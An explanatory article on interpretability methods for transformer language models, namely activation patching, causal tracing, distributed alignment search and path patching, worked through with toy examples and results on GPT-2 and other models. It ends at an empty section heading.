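# Methods for finding which parts of a transformer language model cause a prediction: activation patching, attribution, sparse dictionaries and weight analysis

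## The parts of a transformer and what it means for one to cause a prediction

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Training sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, but leaves no record of what any of them is for. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies the weights and the values that pass through the network to try to work out how a trained model arrives at its output.

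There are several ways to find which parts of a model caused a particular prediction. Some researchers swap internal values between two runs of the model and observe how the output changes. Others estimate the result of such swaps from gradients, rewrite the internal values in terms of learned features, or decompose the weight matrices. Two methods can disagree about the same model on the same sentence, often without either being wrong, because "caused" covers several different claims. Distinguishing those claims requires knowing the parts of a transformer.

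### From tokens to logits

Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards, so exhaustive experiments take little compute. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP). The 144 heads and 12 MLPs are the model's 156 components.

The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, and gets a vector of 768 numbers, to which GPT-2 adds another vector that encodes the token's position. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at every token position. Each component reads from the stream, meaning that it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and then writes to it, meaning that it adds a vector. No component overwrites what is there, although one can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.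 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this additive structure. At any position, the final residual vector is

x_final = embedding + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs).

In GPT-2 small that makes 157 vectors, if each attention layer's bias goes in with its heads. A last matrix, the unembedding W_U, turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary:

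logits = W_U · Norm(x_final).

The softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) converts these logits into probabilities.

The sum is exact, but it shows only what each component added to the stream, not how that contribution depends on earlier components. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream that all the earlier layers have already changed, so the vector it adds may depend entirely on a component in layer 2.

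Normalisation is the other complication. Before each layer reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is a fixed linear operation (plus a constant), which one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The division scales the whole vector by a single number that depends on everything in the stream. Contributions to the logits therefore add up only if the divisor is held at its value from the run being analysed. Removing one component changes the divisor, which slightly rescales all the other contributions.

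### What an attention head computes

Attention heads are the only components that move information between token positions. An MLP layer works on each position separately.

Each head has four small weight matrices: query, key, value and output. In the usual description the head computes a query vector at the position where it will write and a key vector at each position it might read from, and compares them by dot product. It then takes a weighted average of value vectors and sends the result through the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues collapse this into two products. Let x_i be the normalised stream at the destination position i, and x_j the stream at a source position j, which can be i itself or any earlier position. Then

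W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the attention score is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √64,

W_OV = W_O W_V, and the head's output at i is the sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j.

Here A_ij is the attention weight, which the head gets by applying softmax to the scores over all permitted j, and 64 is the length of GPT-2 small's query and key vectors. The QK matrix fixes where the head attends and the OV matrix fixes what it writes once it attends there. (Biases are missing from these formulas. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, restore them by appending a constant 1 to each vector. They also write vectors as rows, so their products appear in a different order, though the computation is the same.)

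We study the products instead of the four separate matrices because the individual queries and keys are partly arbitrary. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix R and W_K by the inverse transpose of R can change every query and key vector in the head, but it leaves the product of the two matrices, and therefore every attention score, the same. Both products are 768 by 768, but each has rank at most 64 because the head's queries, keys and values have only 64 dimensions. A head can therefore read from and write to only low-dimensional subspaces of the stream.

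Splitting a head in two also isolates most of its non-linearity in the part that computes the attention weights. If those weights are stored from one run and held fixed in a second, each head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, apart from normalisation. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply the matrices from input token to output logit. For each head, the product W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E is the embedding, is a table of about 50,000 by 50,000 entries that shows how attending to each token affects every logit. In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit.

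The tables also revealed a kind of bug. A head that raises the logit of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay" must also raise the logit of "bay" in "keep … in bay". This happens because one matrix determines where the head attends and another determines what it writes, and a single head cannot coordinate the two more closely.

### MLP layers, features and superposition

An MLP layer computes

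MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where W_in expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, f is a smooth function that passes large positive values and suppresses negative ones, and W_out brings the result back down. The 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and the freezing trick does not make them simple, since f acts on every neuron at every position. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their main analysis for this reason and called the omission a major weakness.

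Most neurons don't stand for one recognisable thing. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning either, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same model. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of internal values that stand for some property of the input or of the computation, such as "this token is a name".

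Features can outnumber dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three arrows set 120 degrees apart can represent three features. When one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along either of the other arrows gives −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) instead of 0. Setting negative values to zero removes this error. When two features are present together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1, but this matters little if the two rarely occur together. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks on artificial data to see when it arises. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were common. When the features were rare, it represented more of them, despite the interference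 between them.

Components are convenient units for causal questions but may not be natural ones, because a single head can write several unrelated features and many components can contribute to the strength of one feature.

### Three test tasks

Researchers compare methods on tasks simple enough that anyone can say what the right answer is. Three of them recur.

Indirect object identification, or IOI, asks the model to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that does not occur twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the task and went on to find a circuit for it, that is, a subset of components that does most of the work. Their measure of success was the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

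logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, it averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. Raising both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference, so a component that only signals that a name comes next scores zero, however much the model depends on that signal.

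Most experiments pair the prompt under study, called the clean prompt, with a matched corrupted prompt that changes the answer or removes the information that decides it. The choice of corruption affects what an experiment can detect. For the IOI task, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) replaces all the names, as in "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". An example in *Beyond Patching* (2026) has "Lauren and Laura" in the first sentence and changes only the later "Lauren" to "Kristen". Both corruptions remove the repeated name, but the first also changes the other names. A component that only carries "Laura" forward from the first sentence may therefore show up when all the names are replaced but not when only the later "Lauren" changes.

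*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the Greater-Than task. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit continuation above 32 is valid. Because there are many right answers, a score has to combine the valid years and compare them with the invalid ones. The task also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. The *Position-aware* experiments had to drop it for Llama-3-8B because that model's tokenizer does not suit the setup.

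In the gendered-pronoun task, which Mathwin and colleagues studied in 2023, the model continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", and the expected answer is "he". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) pairs this prompt with "That person is a really great friend, isn't". *GKnow* (2026) notes that the task is still common in work on gender in language models.

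The three tasks are useful together because they depend on different parts of the model. IOI relies largely on attention heads that move names between positions. In Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues found that the last MLP layers raise the probability of the later years. The automated search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* found MLP layers more important for the pronoun task than for IOI.

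### What "this component caused the prediction" can mean

Suppose someone reports that head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) caused GPT-2 small to answer "Mary".

People who say that a head caused the model to prefer "Mary" may mean that the head was needed, so the model loses that preference when the head's contribution is removed. Or they may mean that the head was enough, so the model keeps the preference when only the other heads' contributions are removed. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one produces the answer. Each circuit is then enough, but neither is needed. If the model answered correctly only when both circuits produced the answer, each would be needed, but neither would be enough.

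Something close to the either-or case occurs in GPT-2 small. Head 9.9 is one of three heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence in IOI. In the undisturbed model, these three push the logits toward "Mary" more strongly than any other heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once, however, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Taken alone, that number greatly understates how much the three heads normally contribute.

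Whether a component counts as needed also depends on what replaces its output when it is taken away. One can set a head's output to zero, to its average over some set of prompts, or to its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name to copy but keeps the information that there is a name to copy.

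A component can affect a prediction directly or indirectly. It acts directly when the vector it writes reaches the unembedding and changes the logits, and indirectly when a later component reads that vector and changes its own output as a result. Elhage and colleagues found a clear example of indirect action in two-layer models. A head in the first layer writes the identity of the previous token into each position. A head in the second layer, known as an induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed the current token's last occurrence, and copies it. The first head's output need not favour the right answer itself, but the second head can't locate the token to copy without it.

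"Cause" can also refer either to what a component could do or to what it did on a particular input. The weights are the same for every input, so a claim based on them alone describes only what the component would write if given the right input. In the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into separate directions. The leading direction in head 11.7 points toward "her", "herself" and "She", and has a large stretching factor of 22.07. Judging by the weights alone, one would pick it as a cause of feminine pronouns. But its average activation is 0.755 on prompts that call for "he" and 0.774 on prompts that call for "she". Multiplying that gap by the stretching factor gives a difference in output of only about 0.4. For a similar direction in head 10.9, with a factor of only 9.15, the difference is about 8.5. The direction in head 11.7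 pushes toward feminine words almost equally on both kinds of prompt, so it cannot explain why the model says "she" of Mary and "he" of Dave.

Superposition widens this gap. When features share dimensions, their directions overlap, so the weights contain connections between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and regard them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the model in general.

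A fact about one run may also fail to hold on the next. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the indirect object identification (IOI) task prompt by prompt. On two sentence templates for the task, a Pythia model used a shared mechanism built on attention head 4.5, which responds to the repeated name. On one of the templates, the model also used that head on a repeated "to" and sent the result through a further head. The IOI answer may therefore have different causes on different prompts, even within one model.

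### A toy model

The different claims are easier to distinguish in a system small enough to work out by hand. The example here has two components and uses single numbers instead of vectors.

Component A writes a number a, which depends on the prompt. Component B reads what A wrote and writes b = a/4. The output is

y = min(1, a + b).

The sum a + b represents the residual stream. The cap at 1 represents the places in a real model where more input stops making a difference, as when a probability is already close to 1. A affects the output through both its own term in the sum and the term that B computes from it.

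| | a | b | a + b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

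## Activation patching: swapping one internal value between two runs

The most direct way to measure how much A or B matters in the toy model is to change the value it writes and recompute y. Activation patching does the same in a real transformer. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another prompt, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Researchers also call the technique causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, sometimes with small differences in meaning.

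### The procedure

Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the aim is to find the components that carry the information about the landmark. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe an experiment with three runs:

1. Choose a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ only in the thing under study. The replacement should have as many tokens as the original, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.
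2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every component.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with its stored clean value. All later layers now compute from the altered residual stream.
5. Compare the logits with those of the two unpatched runs, then repeat from step 4 for the next component.

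The raw change in logit difference (LD) is hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 3 in the clean run and trails it by 3 in the corrupted run, a patch that makes the two equal has an effect of (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The effect can also be negative, because some components reduce the right answer's lead.

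Patching each of GPT-2 small's 156 components takes 156 patched runs per prompt pair, or over 2,000 when patching each position of a 15-token prompt separately. For large models, researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

One can also patch the whole residual stream at one position, which is coarser. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for beginners that does this with a drag of the mouse. In its example, moving the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the position held enough information about the landmark by layer 20 to change the prediction, but not which component put it there. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with coarse patches and moving to finer ones where the effects are large.

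Coarse patches can still answer a question about timing. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for where models store a planned rhyme while writing a couplet. It inserted hidden states from a run with a different rhyme and checked whether the model switched to that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the position where the patch changed the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the following line break at around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed at the last word.

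### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean value into the corrupted run. In noising, the researcher instead puts a corrupted value into the clean run and observes how much of the clean behaviour disappears. In the toy model, denoising and noising give different results for B.

| Patch | a | b | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 0 | 0 | 0 | falls by 1 |
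| Noise B | 2 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Denoise A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | rises by 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | rises by 0.5 |

Noising tests whether a component is needed. B is not needed, because A alone writes 2 and the cap is 1. Denoising tests whether a component is enough, and B is enough to produce half of the output. Patching A also changes b, so the result is A's total effect, both direct and indirect.

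The same asymmetry arises with two parallel components, which Heimersheim and Nanda treat as inputs to a logic gate. Noising one component at a time finds both when the answer depends on both (an AND gate), but finds neither when one alone is enough (an OR gate). Denoising does the opposite. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss one of these structures.

A component that is "enough" to restore the answer may still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already depends on the clean values of the head and both words, so restoring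 it also restores their effect. Denoising a late component therefore shows that the information had arrived there, but not that the component could have produced the answer without the earlier ones. Path patching, which alters single connections, can distinguish these two cases.

### What to put in the component's place

Noising and denoising need a corrupted prompt, but replacing an output with zero (zero ablation) or with an average (mean ablation) does not. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. The choice between them can reverse a result, even in the toy model. Setting a to zero lowers y from 1 to 0. But if half of the dataset's prompts are clean and half are corrupted, the mean of a is 1. Mean ablation then gives a = 1, b = 0.25 and y = 1, so A appears unnecessary.

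Researchers can also corrupt the input by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, typically with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then denoise components as usual. This method needs no second prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found that it can give different results from a matched prompt. When they restored groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, random noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which almost vanished with matched prompts. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with matched prompts.

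Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was disrupting the model's normal mechanism as well as removing information, and tested this on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it an average attention weight of 0.58. With matched corrupted prompts, which exchanged the roles of the two names, these heads attended just as sharply to the new right answer. Under random noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference with matched prompts (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half of it (0.49) under noise. They call the evidence tentative, and noise does not always give the sharper peaks, since matched prompts did so on some arithmetic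 tasks in GPT-J. They still recommend matched prompts wherever suitable ones exist.

Patching with a matched prompt reveals only the components that process the difference between the two prompts. It misses any component that responds identically to both, however important that component is. Heimersheim and Nanda give several corruptions of "The Colosseum is in". Translating the sentence into Italian helps find the components that handle language, changing it to "The Louvre is in" helps find those that handle the landmark, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" helps find those that determine which attribute the model looks up. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, notes that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task, and uses separate corruptions for the letter of the correct option and for its content.

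The choice of which words to corrupt can change which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second occurrence of the repeated name in IOI, patching with the logit difference found just one of the three main copying heads. When they instead changed the first occurrence and the other name, almost every variant of the method found all three. Missing a head in a single sweep is therefore weak evidence that the head plays no part.

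### Choosing a metric

The next choice is what to measure at the output. The same internal change can shift the probability of the right answer by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, but one of 27% to 73%. A component that always adds 2 can therefore look negligible or decisive depending on the rest of the model.

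Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in IOI, 10.7 and 11.10. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which in this experiment meant an effect below −0.027. But the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it was not detected. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced the probability to 0.0005, and neither head was detected. Measuring effects by the logit difference, which has no lower limit, still detected both heads.

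Both papers therefore prefer the logit difference, which is also close to linear in the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model. The model usually favours the wrong answer in the corrupted run, so the damage lowers that answer's logit and looks like a partial recovery. Looking at the two logits separately avoids this mistake. KL divergence, which compares the full output distributions of two runs, suits cases where no single wrong answer stands out, but it also measures changes unrelated to the task.

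Metrics with a threshold, such as whether the right answer ranks first, are better for a final check than for a search. If ten components each contribute a little, such a metric may show an effect only for the one that happens to move the answer past the threshold. The cap in the toy model causes a similar problem. Noising B lowers the sum before the cap from 2.5 to 2 but leaves y at 1, so B's effect is visible only if one measures the sum.

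### Causal tracing and the dispute over editing

The best-known early use of patching on language models was an attempt to find where they store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), and restored hidden states one at a time. They called the method causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

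Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they built an editing method called ROME, which changes the output matrix W of one MLP layer:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Here k is the vector of neuron values that represents the subject, and C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how such vectors usually vary. The vector Λ is scaled so that Ŵk = v, where v is an output chosen to make the model give the new answer. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6% on the same measure, so this result alone is weak evidence that the location was right.

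In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results for individual facts predict how well edits to those facts work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion weights) already completed correctly. For many of these, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods usually change. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits at a layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

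ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. One of the larger gains came from an artificial task that closely imitates causal tracing, in which the model is trained to give the right answer while the noise stays in the input.

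Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing depend on different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing finds the states that carry a fact during a particular run, whereas editing depends on which weights can override the answer. There may be many places to do that, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location, and a location found by patching is a poor guide to where an edit will work best. Their experiments located facts with random noise and with zeroing, so the results don't show whether matched prompts would predict editing any better.

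The original peak may also be less sharp than it appeared. Causal tracing often restores several neighbouring MLP layers together, and Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of doing this with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for groups of 3 layers, 1.75 times for groups of 5 and 1.59 times for groups of 10. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, so the original result describes the combined effect of a block of layers.

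### When later components compensate

When researchers disabled the copying heads in IOI, other heads took over. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect, a name from a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues. It complicates any method that removes a component and measures the damage, because the damaged model no longer works in the way the researcher set out to study.

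Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the repair is usually incomplete. They cite McGrath and colleagues' estimate that later components make up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, noising a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would show an effect of 0.6. This understates the head's importance, but a sweep would probably still find it. The IOI result shows that the measured effect can be much smaller than this estimate suggests, so the 70% figure can't be used to correct other measurements.

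Backup heads behave roughly like an OR gate, which is a reason to denoise as well as noise. Another option is to noise the suspected backups together with the main heads, but this requires knowing which heads are backups. Some compensation may come from the final normalisation rather than backup heads, because removing a large vector tends to shrink the divisor.

### Patching only part of an activation

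A component's output can hold many features, so researchers often want to patch only one direction in it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns that direction by adjusting a change of coordinates until swapping the chosen coordinates between two runs produces the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output as intended by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive. For example, suppose a layer holds two numbers, (p, q). The first, p, is 1 on "he" prompts and −1 on "she" prompts, but no later component reads it. The second, q, is always 0, although a later component would push the output toward "he" if q rose. The model chooses the pronoun by some other route. Take a "she" prompt with state (−1, 0) and patch it from a "he" prompt with state (1, 0), but only along the diagonal direction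 (1, 1)/√2. The projections of the two states on the diagonal differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The new state is (0, 1), and the output moves toward "he" because q has risen.

Patching p alone does nothing, because nothing downstream uses it, and patching q alone does nothing, because q is 0 in both runs. Patching the diagonal has an effect because it turns the difference in p into a change in q that never occurs on real prompts. This effect therefore does not show that the diagonal stores gender or that the model uses it. A search that scores directions only by whether patching them gives the right output does not rule out such directions.

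Wu and colleagues replied that it was unclear how often this happens in practice. A constructed example can prove that the error is possible, but measuring how common it is requires experiments on real models.

### States the model never reaches

The model never produces the patched state (0, 1) by itself, and other interventions can also create states that it never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states of some kind lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Almost any shape has this problem, except boxes aligned with the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence for DAS, for patches that add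 the average difference between two classes, and for activations rebuilt by sparse autoencoders. In all three cases, the altered states differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from each other.

An unnatural state is often harmless. If a patch adds v to the state h, and the next matrix W maps v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream is affected. The patch becomes a problem when it activates a component that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which one unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄). The network's natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs 0 on all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), on which the unit outputs 0.5, and this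 alone switches the network's decision to A. Adding it to the second class-B input also switches the decision, but through a unit that is active on natural class-A inputs. Both patches produce the expected answer, so the output alone doesn't show that only the second patch used the network's normal mechanism.

To partly remedy this, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS training that pulls patched states toward the average of natural states with the same intended values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. They caution that smaller divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not remove it.

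Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states can identify patches that succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They planted extra pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway had a threshold slightly above anything the test prompts produced, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the model past it. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a random success that depended on a planted pathway above a random one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the patches that depended on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

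A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron to stay within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. In the hardest case, 128 neurons each stayed within range and only their combination was unusual. The score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and more elaborate versions of the test helped only in some settings.

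Their experiments also bear on the dispute between Makelov and Wu. DAS readily found planted pathways of the detectable kind. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes ran mainly through them. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This supports Wu's side for those models, although the check would miss many pathways of the hardest kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, about 30% of its remaining successes on a subject-verb agreement task depended on abnormal activity.

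These results suggest that some current safeguards are weak. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance (distance from the average, scaled by the natural spread in each direction) exceeds 2. In Liu and Chen's pronoun and agreement tests, that distance scored 0.60 to 0.82 on GPT-2. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, it scored only 0.32 to 0.38, even for the pathways that were easier to detect, so using it to flag patches would more often have flagged the wrong ones.

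*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched states in Gemma 3 stayed within the natural range of direction and length. By itself, this check has the same weakness. The paper also has a stronger argument. The interventions disturbed several token positions by similar amounts, but only one position had the predicted effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would not produce that pattern, but a hidden pathway that only this position can activate might.

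## Path patching and the search for circuits

Corrupting A in the toy model lowers y from 1 to 0, but this doesn't separate the effect of A's own term in the sum from the effect of the term that B computes from A. Patching a head in a transformer likewise measures only its total effect over every route to the logits. Finding a circuit requires knowing which components pass information to which others, and that requires changing one connection at a time.

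Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of indirect object identification (IOI). *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to arbitrary sets of paths.

### Patching one connection

The researcher chooses a sender, which is the head whose output will change, and a receiver. The receiver is either one input of a later head (its query, key or value) or the final residual stream. Wang and colleagues' algorithm has five steps:

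1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. The frozen heads cannot react to the change, so it cannot reach the receiver through them.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
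4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver computes as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run, and average over many prompt pairs (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

If the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. If the receiver is a later head's query, it measures how much the sender affects the output by changing where that head attends.

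In the toy model, A has two connections, one to the output and one to B. Path patching can corrupt either one alone.

| Corrupted connection | a as the output reads it | a as B reads it | b | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| A to output | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | falls by 0.5 |
| A to B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | falls by 1 |

### Why path effects do not add up

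Corrupting the direct connection alone lowers y by 0.5, and corrupting the connection through B alone doesn't change it, but corrupting both lowers y by 1. The effects don't add up because of the cap. Before the cap, the direct route contributes 2 and the route through B contributes 0.5, for a total of 2.5. In the clean run, the sum stays above the cap even without B's 0.5, so losing it doesn't change y. After corrupting the direct route, only B's 0.5 remains, so losing it lowers y by another 0.5.

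The effect of a route therefore depends on the state of the other routes, and neither order of corrupting them is more correct. The route through B has an effect of 0 if corrupted first and 0.5 if corrupted second, while the direct route has an effect of 0.5 if first and 1 if second.

The effects of individual paths add up exactly to the total effect only when everything downstream is linear. In a transformer, the attention softmax, the MLP neurons, normalisation and heads that compensate for damage elsewhere all break this condition. Patching a head's connections one by one therefore can't split its total effect into percentages, and an effect of zero doesn't prove that a connection carries no information.

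### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a set of paths together. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, and all the others receive the corrupted prompt. To make this possible, they rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. For the toy model this gives

y(x₁, x₂) = min(1, a(x₁) + a(x₂)/4),

where x₁ is the prompt that feeds the direct route and x₂ the prompt that feeds the route through B. Using the same prompt for both gives back the original model. The score is

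proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output when only the listed paths stay clean) / (average change when every path is corrupted).

If the list contains only the direct route, y stays at 1 and the list explains 100%. If it contains only the route through B, y is 0.5 and the list explains 50%. The score measures whether the listed paths are enough to reproduce the output, so a perfect score does not mean the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority fully explains the outcome, although the remaining voters work in the same way.

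A low score is more informative because it shows that an explanation leaves something out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. On ordinary web text, the paths in that account (through the first-layer head that records the previous token, or straight from the embedding) explained only 28.2% of the effect that two apparent induction heads had on the model's loss. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, and letting the induction heads use up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%.

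They then looked at the words on which the patched model did worse than the original. Many had already appeared in the text, which suggested that one of the two heads also copies tokens that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them. Including the paths for this second behaviour raised the score to 73.5%, which still left over a quarter of the effect unexplained in a model with only 16 heads.

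### What a path-patching result depends on

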